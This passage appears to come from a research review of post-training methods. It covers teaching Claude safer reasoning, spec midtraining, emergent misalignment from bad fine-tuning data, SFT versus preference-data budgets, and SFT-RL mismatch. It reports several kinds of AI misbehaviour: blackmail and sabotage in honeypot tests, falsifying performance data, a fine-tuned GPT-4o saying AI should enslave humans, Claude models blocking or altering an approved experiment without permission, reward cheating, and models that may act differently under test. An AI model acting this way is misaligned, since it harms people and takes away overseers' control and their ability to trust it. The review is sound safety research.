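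Next, they added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote its answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective version told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told Claude to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. Training on the resulting answers cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

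Two published excerpts illustrate the change. In the one written without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system. It mostly discusses its own goals and the rival's safety record, then adds that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the one written with them, an AI tempted to alter performance data calls this falsifying records. It agrees that the performance measure is unfair and decides to object through the proper channels. Both choices are right and both answers contain some moral reasoning, so they differ in degree. But some of the answers written without the instructions ignored the chance to misbehave. Such an answer passes the filter without showing the student model how to resist temptation.

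The number of examples doesn't explain the gain, since results were similar when the team cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. But besides changing the reasons, the instructions encouraged openness and deference to people, which rule out blackmail fairly directly. The answers may also have been longer. A cleaner experiment would keep the action and the length the same and vary only the explanation.

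In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice. Claude has no tools and nothing at stake. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
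|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, right choice only | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with better reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the test can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without making the model behave better elsewhere. Anthropic included such dilemmas in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, and the model then almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

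### How Anthropic wrote the advice data

The standard for these answers was Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data in a pipeline of six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can cover.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
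3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the draft and rewrite it, for example by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. Have Claude answer, with a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit more closely.

The team then left out individual steps and trained new models on the results. Without the fourth step, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's 1%. Without the sixth, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The first answers already followed instructions based on the constitution, but training the student model on them barely reduced misalignment unless Claude had revised them first.

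No stronger model was involved, so the gain came from having the same model revise its draft with the standard provided. This fits the argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one. The pipeline also produces something very similar to preference data, since each final answer is an improved version of a known draft, but SFT trains only on the final answer and discards the draft.

One example, which the team chose at random, shows the kind of answer this produces. A cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and the architect is considering 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, because the choice depends on details of the grid and belongs with the people responsible for it. It suggests automating only the measures that are easy to reverse and finding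 ways to speed up human approval. A rater comparing two answers for helpfulness might well have preferred one that gave a number.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering the transcripts of dilemmas with the reward model from Claude's RLHF, which Anthropic calls a preference model. This worked even worse than the simple check that had reduced misconduct to 15%. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good conduct in these situations, much like Claude itself at the time. More RLHF with the same preference model would probably have had the same weakness. But the result applies to only one preference model, and a developer could train a better one on new judgements about agents.

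### Explaining the reasons before showing the behaviour

The same set of correct choices can usually be explained by several different reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) demonstrates this with preferences about cheese. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might be learning to value affordable things, to favour American things, or only to prefer one cheese to another.

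The team wrote two model specs, which describe how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The team trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents discussing the first spec, and another on documents discussing the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed these values less strongly, so the examples also contributed.

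Li and colleagues then applied the method to agents. Their spec for this experiment explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of conversations with one question and one answer, but in the test, an email agent discovered that the company might replace it and had a chance to leak secrets or put an employee in danger.

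| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor alignment fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. With the documents, Li and colleagues matched the results of fine-tuning alone using about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5 and a sixtieth for Qwen3. The reduction for Qwen3 was only tenfold when the fine-tuning answers included written-out reasoning. These ratios leave out the 41 million tokens of documents, so the reduction in total data is much smaller, if there is one.

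The advantage also shrank as the team added fine-tuning data. On Qwen3, with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone caught up with the combined method. Explanatory documents and many demonstrations with reasoning therefore look like substitutes in this setting. However, both methods brought misconduct close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them. The team also trained each model in this comparison only once.

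The experiment supports the idea that reasons matter, but with more qualifications than the cheese example. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One stated the rules alone, one added the values behind them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, so some of the benefit may come from detail of any kind. Explanations did better than subrules on one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate of this fault was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

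Kutasov and colleagues lowered the blackmail rate of an early version of Claude from 65% to 19% by training it on similar documents, a large set of texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories didn't involve blackmail and showed an AI character setting boundaries or staying calm in an ordinary difficult conversation. When the team converted documents into questions and answers, models learned the content of the constitution less well. The researchers suggest that documents are better for teaching knowledge, and conversations for teaching a model how to use it.

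### After reinforcement learning

Early gains would matter little if later training erased them. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a Haiku-sized model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. One had received only general fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had trained on high-quality conversations as well. The early improvements lasted, and the team reports that they interacted positively with reinforcement learning. That would mean the two stages complement each other, though the models were small by Anthropic's standards.

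Data quality also mattered during reinforcement learning. Most of the harmlessness tasks were plain chats containing a harmful request. When the team added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need to some of these tasks, the model improved faster on the honeypot test. The team also reports that using the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, had a similar effect to using them in SFT. The choice of situations and the standard for judging them may therefore matter more than the training stage in which they are used.

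Kutasov and colleagues state that careful documents and demonstrations do not replace good reinforcement learning. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later tasks reward cheating. A developer who skipped preference training but kept reinforcement learning on code or mathematics would still face this problem.

### How a few bad examples spread

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also cause harmful behavior far outside the data's subject. Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, reports that the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For instance, the model suggested that AI should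 enslave humans.

Twenty percent is probably too high as a general figure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

The reason given for an example also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that models in the original study did not become broadly misaligned if the prompt explained that the insecure code was for teaching. The code had the same flaws, but the request gave the model a harmless reason to write it.

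*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposes a mechanism for this. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such a character because doing so makes bad advice more probable, and the character's other habits come with it. To test the idea, the team broke GPT-4o's internal activations down into millions of simpler features and looked for those that had grown stronger after fine-tuning. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it artificially made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

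In their other experiments, data more ordinary than insecure code also caused misalignment. Wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than the code did, and subtle errors caused slightly more than glaring ones. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. During SFT, a version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the normal one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers could also cause misalignment, so the effect isn't limited to training on demonstrations.

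**The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment** depends on what else is in the training set. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% was insecure. Paulo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on bad career advice alone. A random 5% of the set, about 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than all 5,900. This suggests that a few hundred bad examples can be enough when no good ones are mixed in, although the two teams used different models and data.

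Bad examples also differ in their effects, and the differences are hard to see. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each example contributed to misalignment by comparing its effect on the model's parameters with the direction that made misaligned answers more likely. They then retrained models on selected examples to check the estimates. Training on 5% of the data produced misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%, depending on the selection. A standard safety classifier classified all the examples as harmful, but it was worse than the estimates at predicting which would matter most when the team removed a fifth of the data. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer can't rely entirely on a list compiled for another model.

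The damage is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misaligned answers. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to suppress the general misbehaviour without fully undoing the original habit. The team advises developers to prioritise checking the correctness of data used near the end of training.

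Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training. One model had learned 93% of the task by the eighth of 40 steps, before any measurable misalignment, so they recommend stopping early. But Paulo and colleagues found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The results probably differ partly because of the type of data and partly because Schreiber and Goldstein count only misconduct beyond what fine-tuning on secure code causes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that results also depend on the choice of judge and the cut-off for a bad answer.

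### A narrow test and few outside checks

Much of the evidence on what makes a good example has a similar weakness, because it depends on a few honeypot scenarios that the best-trained models now almost always pass. Even a perfect score is limited evidence, since a model that passes 300 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of 1%. Kutasov and colleagues report a 0% failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and caution that this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

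Newer scenarios support that caution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent on an AI research team objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. In some runs, several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, blocked or altered the experiment without permission, even though all of them had received Anthropic's improved training. They told the team what they had done, and none of the Claude models tested in this scenario sabotaged the work secretly. Teaching a model to reason about ethics might make it more willing to act on its own conclusions, but models from other companies also intervened openly, so the training may not be the cause.

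Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and ran each model only 20 times, so their results don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The results also can't rule out that a model suspected a test and behaved differently because of it. The same doubt applies to the low rates on the original scenarios.

*Teaching Claude Why* and *Model Spec Midtraining* share three authors, so they are not fully independent. The Claude results are difficult for outsiders to check. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which tried to reproduce a different Anthropic experiment, explains that outsiders have neither Claude's parameters nor the details of its later training. The experiments on Qwen and Llama are easier to repeat, because those models are public and Li and colleagues released their code.

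The closest thing to an outside replication is Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, an informal report on adapting both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team fine-tuned the model on single-turn advice, then tested it in four quite different settings, including the original agent test and one where the model acted as therapist to a client with worsening delusions. Fine-tuning improved behaviour mildly to significantly in all four, and midtraining on documents helped in most. The team came to think that critiquing and rewriting answers was the most important stage to get right. The results show that the approach isn't limited to Claude, although this is still a company testing its own model.

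Midtraining was much harder to get right than Anthropic's results might suggest. Google DeepMind's researchers worked for many weeks without a positive result, and early versions often damaged the model's abilities. Some models could recite the desired traits before reliably showing them in conversation.

Individually good examples could also add up to a bad dataset. To teach the model when to check with a user, the team wrote conversations in which it sensibly asked for clarification. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The dataset contained too few examples in which the right response was simply to answer. The team now uses a language model to search whole datasets for patterns that occur too often.

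Google DeepMind also compared demonstrations with preference data. For each prompt, the researchers paired a good answer with one the model had written without being told to show the chosen trait. They trained on these pairs with a variant of DPO, because ordinary DPO had mostly made the rejected answers less likely without making the good ones more likely. The variant was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable, so the team decided it wasn't worth using in place of SFT. For instilling a chosen trait, well-made demonstrations did about as well as preference pairs built from similar material. The comparison didn't include RLHF or people's judgements of the trained model's own mistakes.

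## How should a developer divide effort between stages?

A developer with a fixed budget must decide how much to spend on demonstrations and how much on judgements about which answer is better. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues tested many splits on four tasks. Demonstrations alone worked best when the budget covered fewer than about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, training on some demonstrations and then on a larger number of preference pairs usually produced the best models.

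### Splitting a fixed number of examples

The team completed over 1,000 fine-tuning runs, mainly on the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following explicit instructions and solving school mathematics problems. For each task, they set a total of between 100 and 20,000 examples, then used all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of them for SFT and the rest for DPO. At first, they counted a demonstration and a preference pair as one example each, regardless of cost.

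The best split shifted towards preference data as the total number of examples grew. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples (1,250 SFT demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs) did about as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). The larger set had more of both, which suggests that the extra demonstrations had mostly stopped helping, or that heavy SFT had left DPO with less to improve. The result doesn't show that a pair is generally more useful than a demonstration. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

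DPO without any SFT had worked badly in mathematics, so the team measured how few demonstrations would fix the problem. They kept the total at 10,000 examples and used 1,000, 100 or none of them for SFT. Instruction following improved gradually with more demonstrations, but mathematics improved sharply with even a few. The team reports that giving SFT less than 10% of the budget improved results by 15–20% on tests such as GSM8K.

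In one published example, the model had to work out the price of some boots that cost five dollars more than two pairs of heels together, where one pair cost $33 and the other twice as much. The correct answer is $104. The base model answered $200 without showing any working. After training on 10,000 preference pairs and no demonstrations, the model wrote numbered steps but repeated one meaningless sum five times. With 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 preference pairs, it got the right answer.

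The mathematics budget leaves out the 1,000 demonstrations that the team used to fine-tune a Llama model before sampling answers from it for the preference pairs. Even the runs with no SFT therefore relied on SFT indirectly, and a team starting from nothing would have to pay for those demonstrations too. The helpfulness budget also leaves out the cost of ratings, since the team used the highest-rated answers in an existing dataset as demonstrations.

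### What $10,000 buys

The best split also depends on prices. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite up to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. At those prices, $10,000 buys either 10,000 demonstrations or a mixture of 2,500 demonstrations and about 11,200 comparisons, and their results favour the mixture.

The second and third rows of the table show what happens if expert demonstrations cost ten times as much. In the second row, ordinary workers can still judge the answers at the old price, while in the third, judging also requires experts. The last column keeps one demonstration for every nine comparisons, close to the share that restored performance in mathematics.

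| Price of a demonstration / comparison | Demonstrations only | A quarter of the money on demonstrations | One demonstration per nine comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 / $0.67 | 10,000 | 2,500 + 11,200 | 1,420 + 12,800 |
| $10.00 / $0.67 | 1,000 | 250 + 11,200 | 620 + 5,610 |
| $10.00 / $6.70 | 1,000 | 250 + 1,120 | 140 + 1,280 |

When only demonstrations become more expensive, the case for preference data gets stronger, but the developer still needs enough demonstrations to start from. A quarter of the budget would buy only 250 demonstrations, about 2% of all the examples. For mathematics, it would probably be safer to buy about 620, which would take 62% of the budget and still leave a dataset that is nine-tenths comparisons.

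The best split depends on how many examples the developer can afford, as well as on the relative price of the two kinds of data. If both kinds cost ten times as much, the same budget covers a mixture of only about 1,400 examples. That is close to the size below which SFT alone did best, so demonstrations become a reasonable choice again.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested several price ratios for mathematics and instruction following on Llama 3.1 8B, with a demonstration costing from ten times as much as a comparison to a fifth as much. SFT alone was worthwhile only with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

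The developer could also have a model write the data. The team paid $0.0023 for each demonstration from GPT-4o, so 20,000 would cost about $46. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour, on processors rented for $1.75 an hour. At these prices, a developer can try several splits instead of estimating the best one in advance. Preference data can be even cheaper if the developer pairs answers from two weak models without a judge, as Geng and colleagues did.

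### What experts charge now

The prices for human work above come from papers published in 2021 and 2024, and specialist work now costs far more. Mercor, an American company, hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers. The Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, gives Mercor's average pay as $111 an hour. Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, while AI trainers in general average about $31.

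The developer pays more than the worker receives. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so an hour of work that pays the contractor $111 costs the developer roughly $167.

Hourly rates don't give a price per example, because some examples take much longer than others. One Mercor worker, interviewed in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), was on a project where people wrote a prompt, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each item took several hours and then went to other workers for review. If an item takes three hours, it costs the developer about $500 at Mercor's average rate, before review. If an expert could compare two finished answers in 15 minutes, each comparison would cost about $42, a twelfth as much.

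These estimates are rough but consistent with prices for a similar product, reinforcement learning tasks. Barber and Denain's post for the research organisation Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people who build or buy these tasks. Each task consists of a prompt and a way to grade attempts, and several interviewees said one usually costs $200 to $2,000. Exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights.

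At $500 each, 1,000 demonstrations would cost $500,000, and $10,000 would buy only 20. Many teams that need expert data can therefore afford fewer than 100 examples, the smallest budget in *Balancing the Budget*. The natural reading of its results is still to collect demonstrations first, but this is an extrapolation to budgets smaller than those tested.

Cheaper training data can cost more overall. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each reinforcement learning task, so a faulty $200 task can waste far more than its price. Their interviewees also found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them, so a budget that covers only writing examples leaves out much of the effort.

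### Where the simple split stops applying

*Balancing the Budget* covers a narrower choice than most developers face. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all preference training used fixed datasets. The team mainly used DPO and sometimes KTO, neither of which needs a reward model. Preference data might be more useful with RLHF, because a reward model can grade any number of new answers, but RLHF would also need more computing and engineering.

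The team trained for one task at a time, so the threshold of about 1,000 examples applies to a single skill. An assistant with 30 distinct skills might need 30,000 examples before preference data became the better choice for all of them. It might need far fewer if training on one skill helped with others, but the experiments can't show whether such training improves or damages other skills.

The team also did not vary the quality of the demonstrations within each task, although quality is central to the case for replacing preference training with curation. A developer who could buy either 10,000 ordinary demonstrations or 1,000 excellent ones would need to know how each set changes the benefit of later comparisons. The experiments did not measure safety either.

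### Good SFT scores can mislead

Developers often choose SFT data by testing each model straight after fine-tuning and passing the best one to the next stage. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works when the next stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, trained them further with reinforcement learning, and measured their accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

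In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Repeating the same data was one cause of this mismatch. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four passes through the data, but its final accuracy stopped improving after two. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SFT greatly improved accuracy at first but lowered final accuracy.

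The choice of examples had a similar effect. Training on short solutions raised SFT accuracy quickly, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote. But these models gained less from reinforcement learning and performed much worse afterward than models trained on a random selection. A developer who chooses data by SFT accuracy could therefore reject the better dataset.

Kang and colleagues found a more reliable guide, which is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. They estimate this from a larger number of attempts. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are right, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes a right one is

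$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A model that solves a problem in only four of 256 attempts has about a 69% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

Suppose one model solves the same half of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. It scores 50% whether it gets one attempt at each problem or 64. A second model has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, so it scores 30% with one attempt and almost 100% with 64. Reinforcement learning can improve the second model on nearly every problem, but it can't improve the first, because the first model's attempts at any one problem are all right or all wrong.

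The table shows how well each measure predicted the final order of the models, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Model and what the team varied | Accuracy with one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, amount and repetition of data | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, amount and repetition of data | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

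Sampling that many answers takes a lot of compute, but each of the team's reinforcement learning runs took up to five days. Testing the SFT models first could let a developer skip many such runs.

The finding covers only mathematics and checkable rewards. Kang and colleagues leave DPO for future work, though the same problem could plausibly arise there, since ideal preference training also reweights answers the model already gives. For open-ended requests, a developer would need a judge to decide whether any of the 64 answers was good. The Llama and Mistral models also weren't base models, since their developers had already post-trained them.

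### Returns at each stage

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied the whole training sequence. They trained over 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters. After pretraining on web pages, most models went through midtraining on mathematical text, SFT on worked problems and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The team varied the amount of data at one stage at a time to see how each change affected later stages.

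Pretraining beyond about 80 billion tokens brought little benefit. For the 1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on general language tests rose from about 46% with 20 billion tokens to 52% with 80 billion, but the next 80 billion added less than a point. The gains from extra pretraining measured after SFT and reinforcement learning also levelled off at around 80 billion tokens, and some scores on subjects outside mathematics fell when pretraining went beyond 160 billion.

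Midtraining was much more useful. After the same SFT, a model with no midtraining solved 6% of school mathematics problems, while one midtrained on 50 billion tokens of mathematics solved 19%. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general web text raised the result to 21%, apparently because the model forgot less of its earlier training.

Midtraining also increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Without midtraining, reinforcement learning made some results worse than SFT alone, but the gain tended to grow as the team added mathematical text during midtraining. In contrast, SFT behaved more like a partial substitute for reinforcement learning, since more SFT left less for reinforcement learning to add.

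The team then divided 100,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning. On mathematics, accuracy rose as SFT received more of the examples, up to about 70,000. On other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and questions about tables, the best results came from giving 10,000 examples to SFT and 90,000 to reinforcement learning. These results suggest that a developer should favour SFT if they know exactly what users will ask, and reinforcement learning if they expect unfamiliar requests.

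These models are small and their scores are low. The 4-billion-parameter model that did best in one comparison solved only 28% of the mathematics problems on its first attempt after all four stages. Qi and colleagues did not study preference training or safety, so their results don't apply directly to the choice between demonstrations and human comparisons.

Another reason early choices take a lot of compute to test is that a fair comparison of pretraining datasets needs a complete run for each one. The team compared a snapshot taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with a model whose entire run was 40 billion tokens. After the same SFT, the snapshot solved 9% of the easiest competition problems within 16 attempts, and the model with the complete run solved 18%. Developers reduce the size of the training updates towards the end of a run, and the snapshot had missed that phase.

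Later stages are much easier to repeat. Olmo 3's trial DPO runs took hours, while its base model took weeks to train. A developer can correct poor preference data within a week, but may have to wait until the next model to correct poor pretraining data.

### Advice for three kinds of developer

A small team using someone else's base model should start with demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations had an advantage over preference pairs on single tasks with 100 to about 1,000 examples. With more examples, their results support using a tenth to a quarter for SFT and the rest for preference pairs, at least on models similar in size to those they tested.

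Buying the data in rounds also seems sensible, though none of these studies tested this. The team could write 200 demonstrations, fine-tune the model and read its answers before buying more. If the answers have the wrong form or leave out a whole type of request, more demonstrations should help. If the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, comparisons of its answers would probably help more.

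For tasks with checkable answers, reinforcement learning may be a better use of the money than preference pairs if the model already succeeds occasionally. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted it to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. They also described SFT as more practical when good solutions are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. A good task can serve both stages, because the model's successful attempts can become SFT demonstrations.

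A developer that pretrains its own models has more reason to put effort into early stages. Qi and colleagues measured how midtraining benefits later stages in small models, and Akter and colleagues found a lasting advantage from early reasoning data at 8 billion parameters. Applying these results to the largest models, or to conduct instead of reasoning, is an inference.

A developer should probably put material that may need revision near the end of base-model training. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI late in training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and repeating the late stage takes much less compute than repeating the full run. Documents that explain the intended behaviour might also reduce the number of demonstrations needed, as they did in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

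How a company divides the work can matter as well. Kang and colleagues note that SFT and reinforcement learning often belong to separate teams, each working towards its own scores. Since a higher SFT score can lead to a worse final model, it would make sense to judge the SFT team by how well the final model performs.

**For a safety-critical product**, this advice is almost entirely inferred, because none of these budget experiments measured safety. A developer shouldn't drop preference training just because a model trained on curated data matches a fuller pipeline on an average of mathematics and chat tests. Demonstrations should cover the situations in which the product could do serious harm, and the developer should compare models on the answers they generate in those situations, including any tool use.

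Some of the budget should also go to testing. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Checking the answers would cost around $2,000 at $0.67 each, or about $126,000 if each took an expert 15 minutes and cost $42. The higher figure could easily exceed the price of the training data.

Even a test of 3,000 answers would be too small to detect some valuable improvements. Suppose preference training cuts serious failures from one in 10,000 answers to one in 20,000. A product that gives ten million answers a year would have 500 fewer serious failures, but the test would most likely find none with or without preference training. The developer would have to decide whether to keep preference training before they could measure its main benefit.
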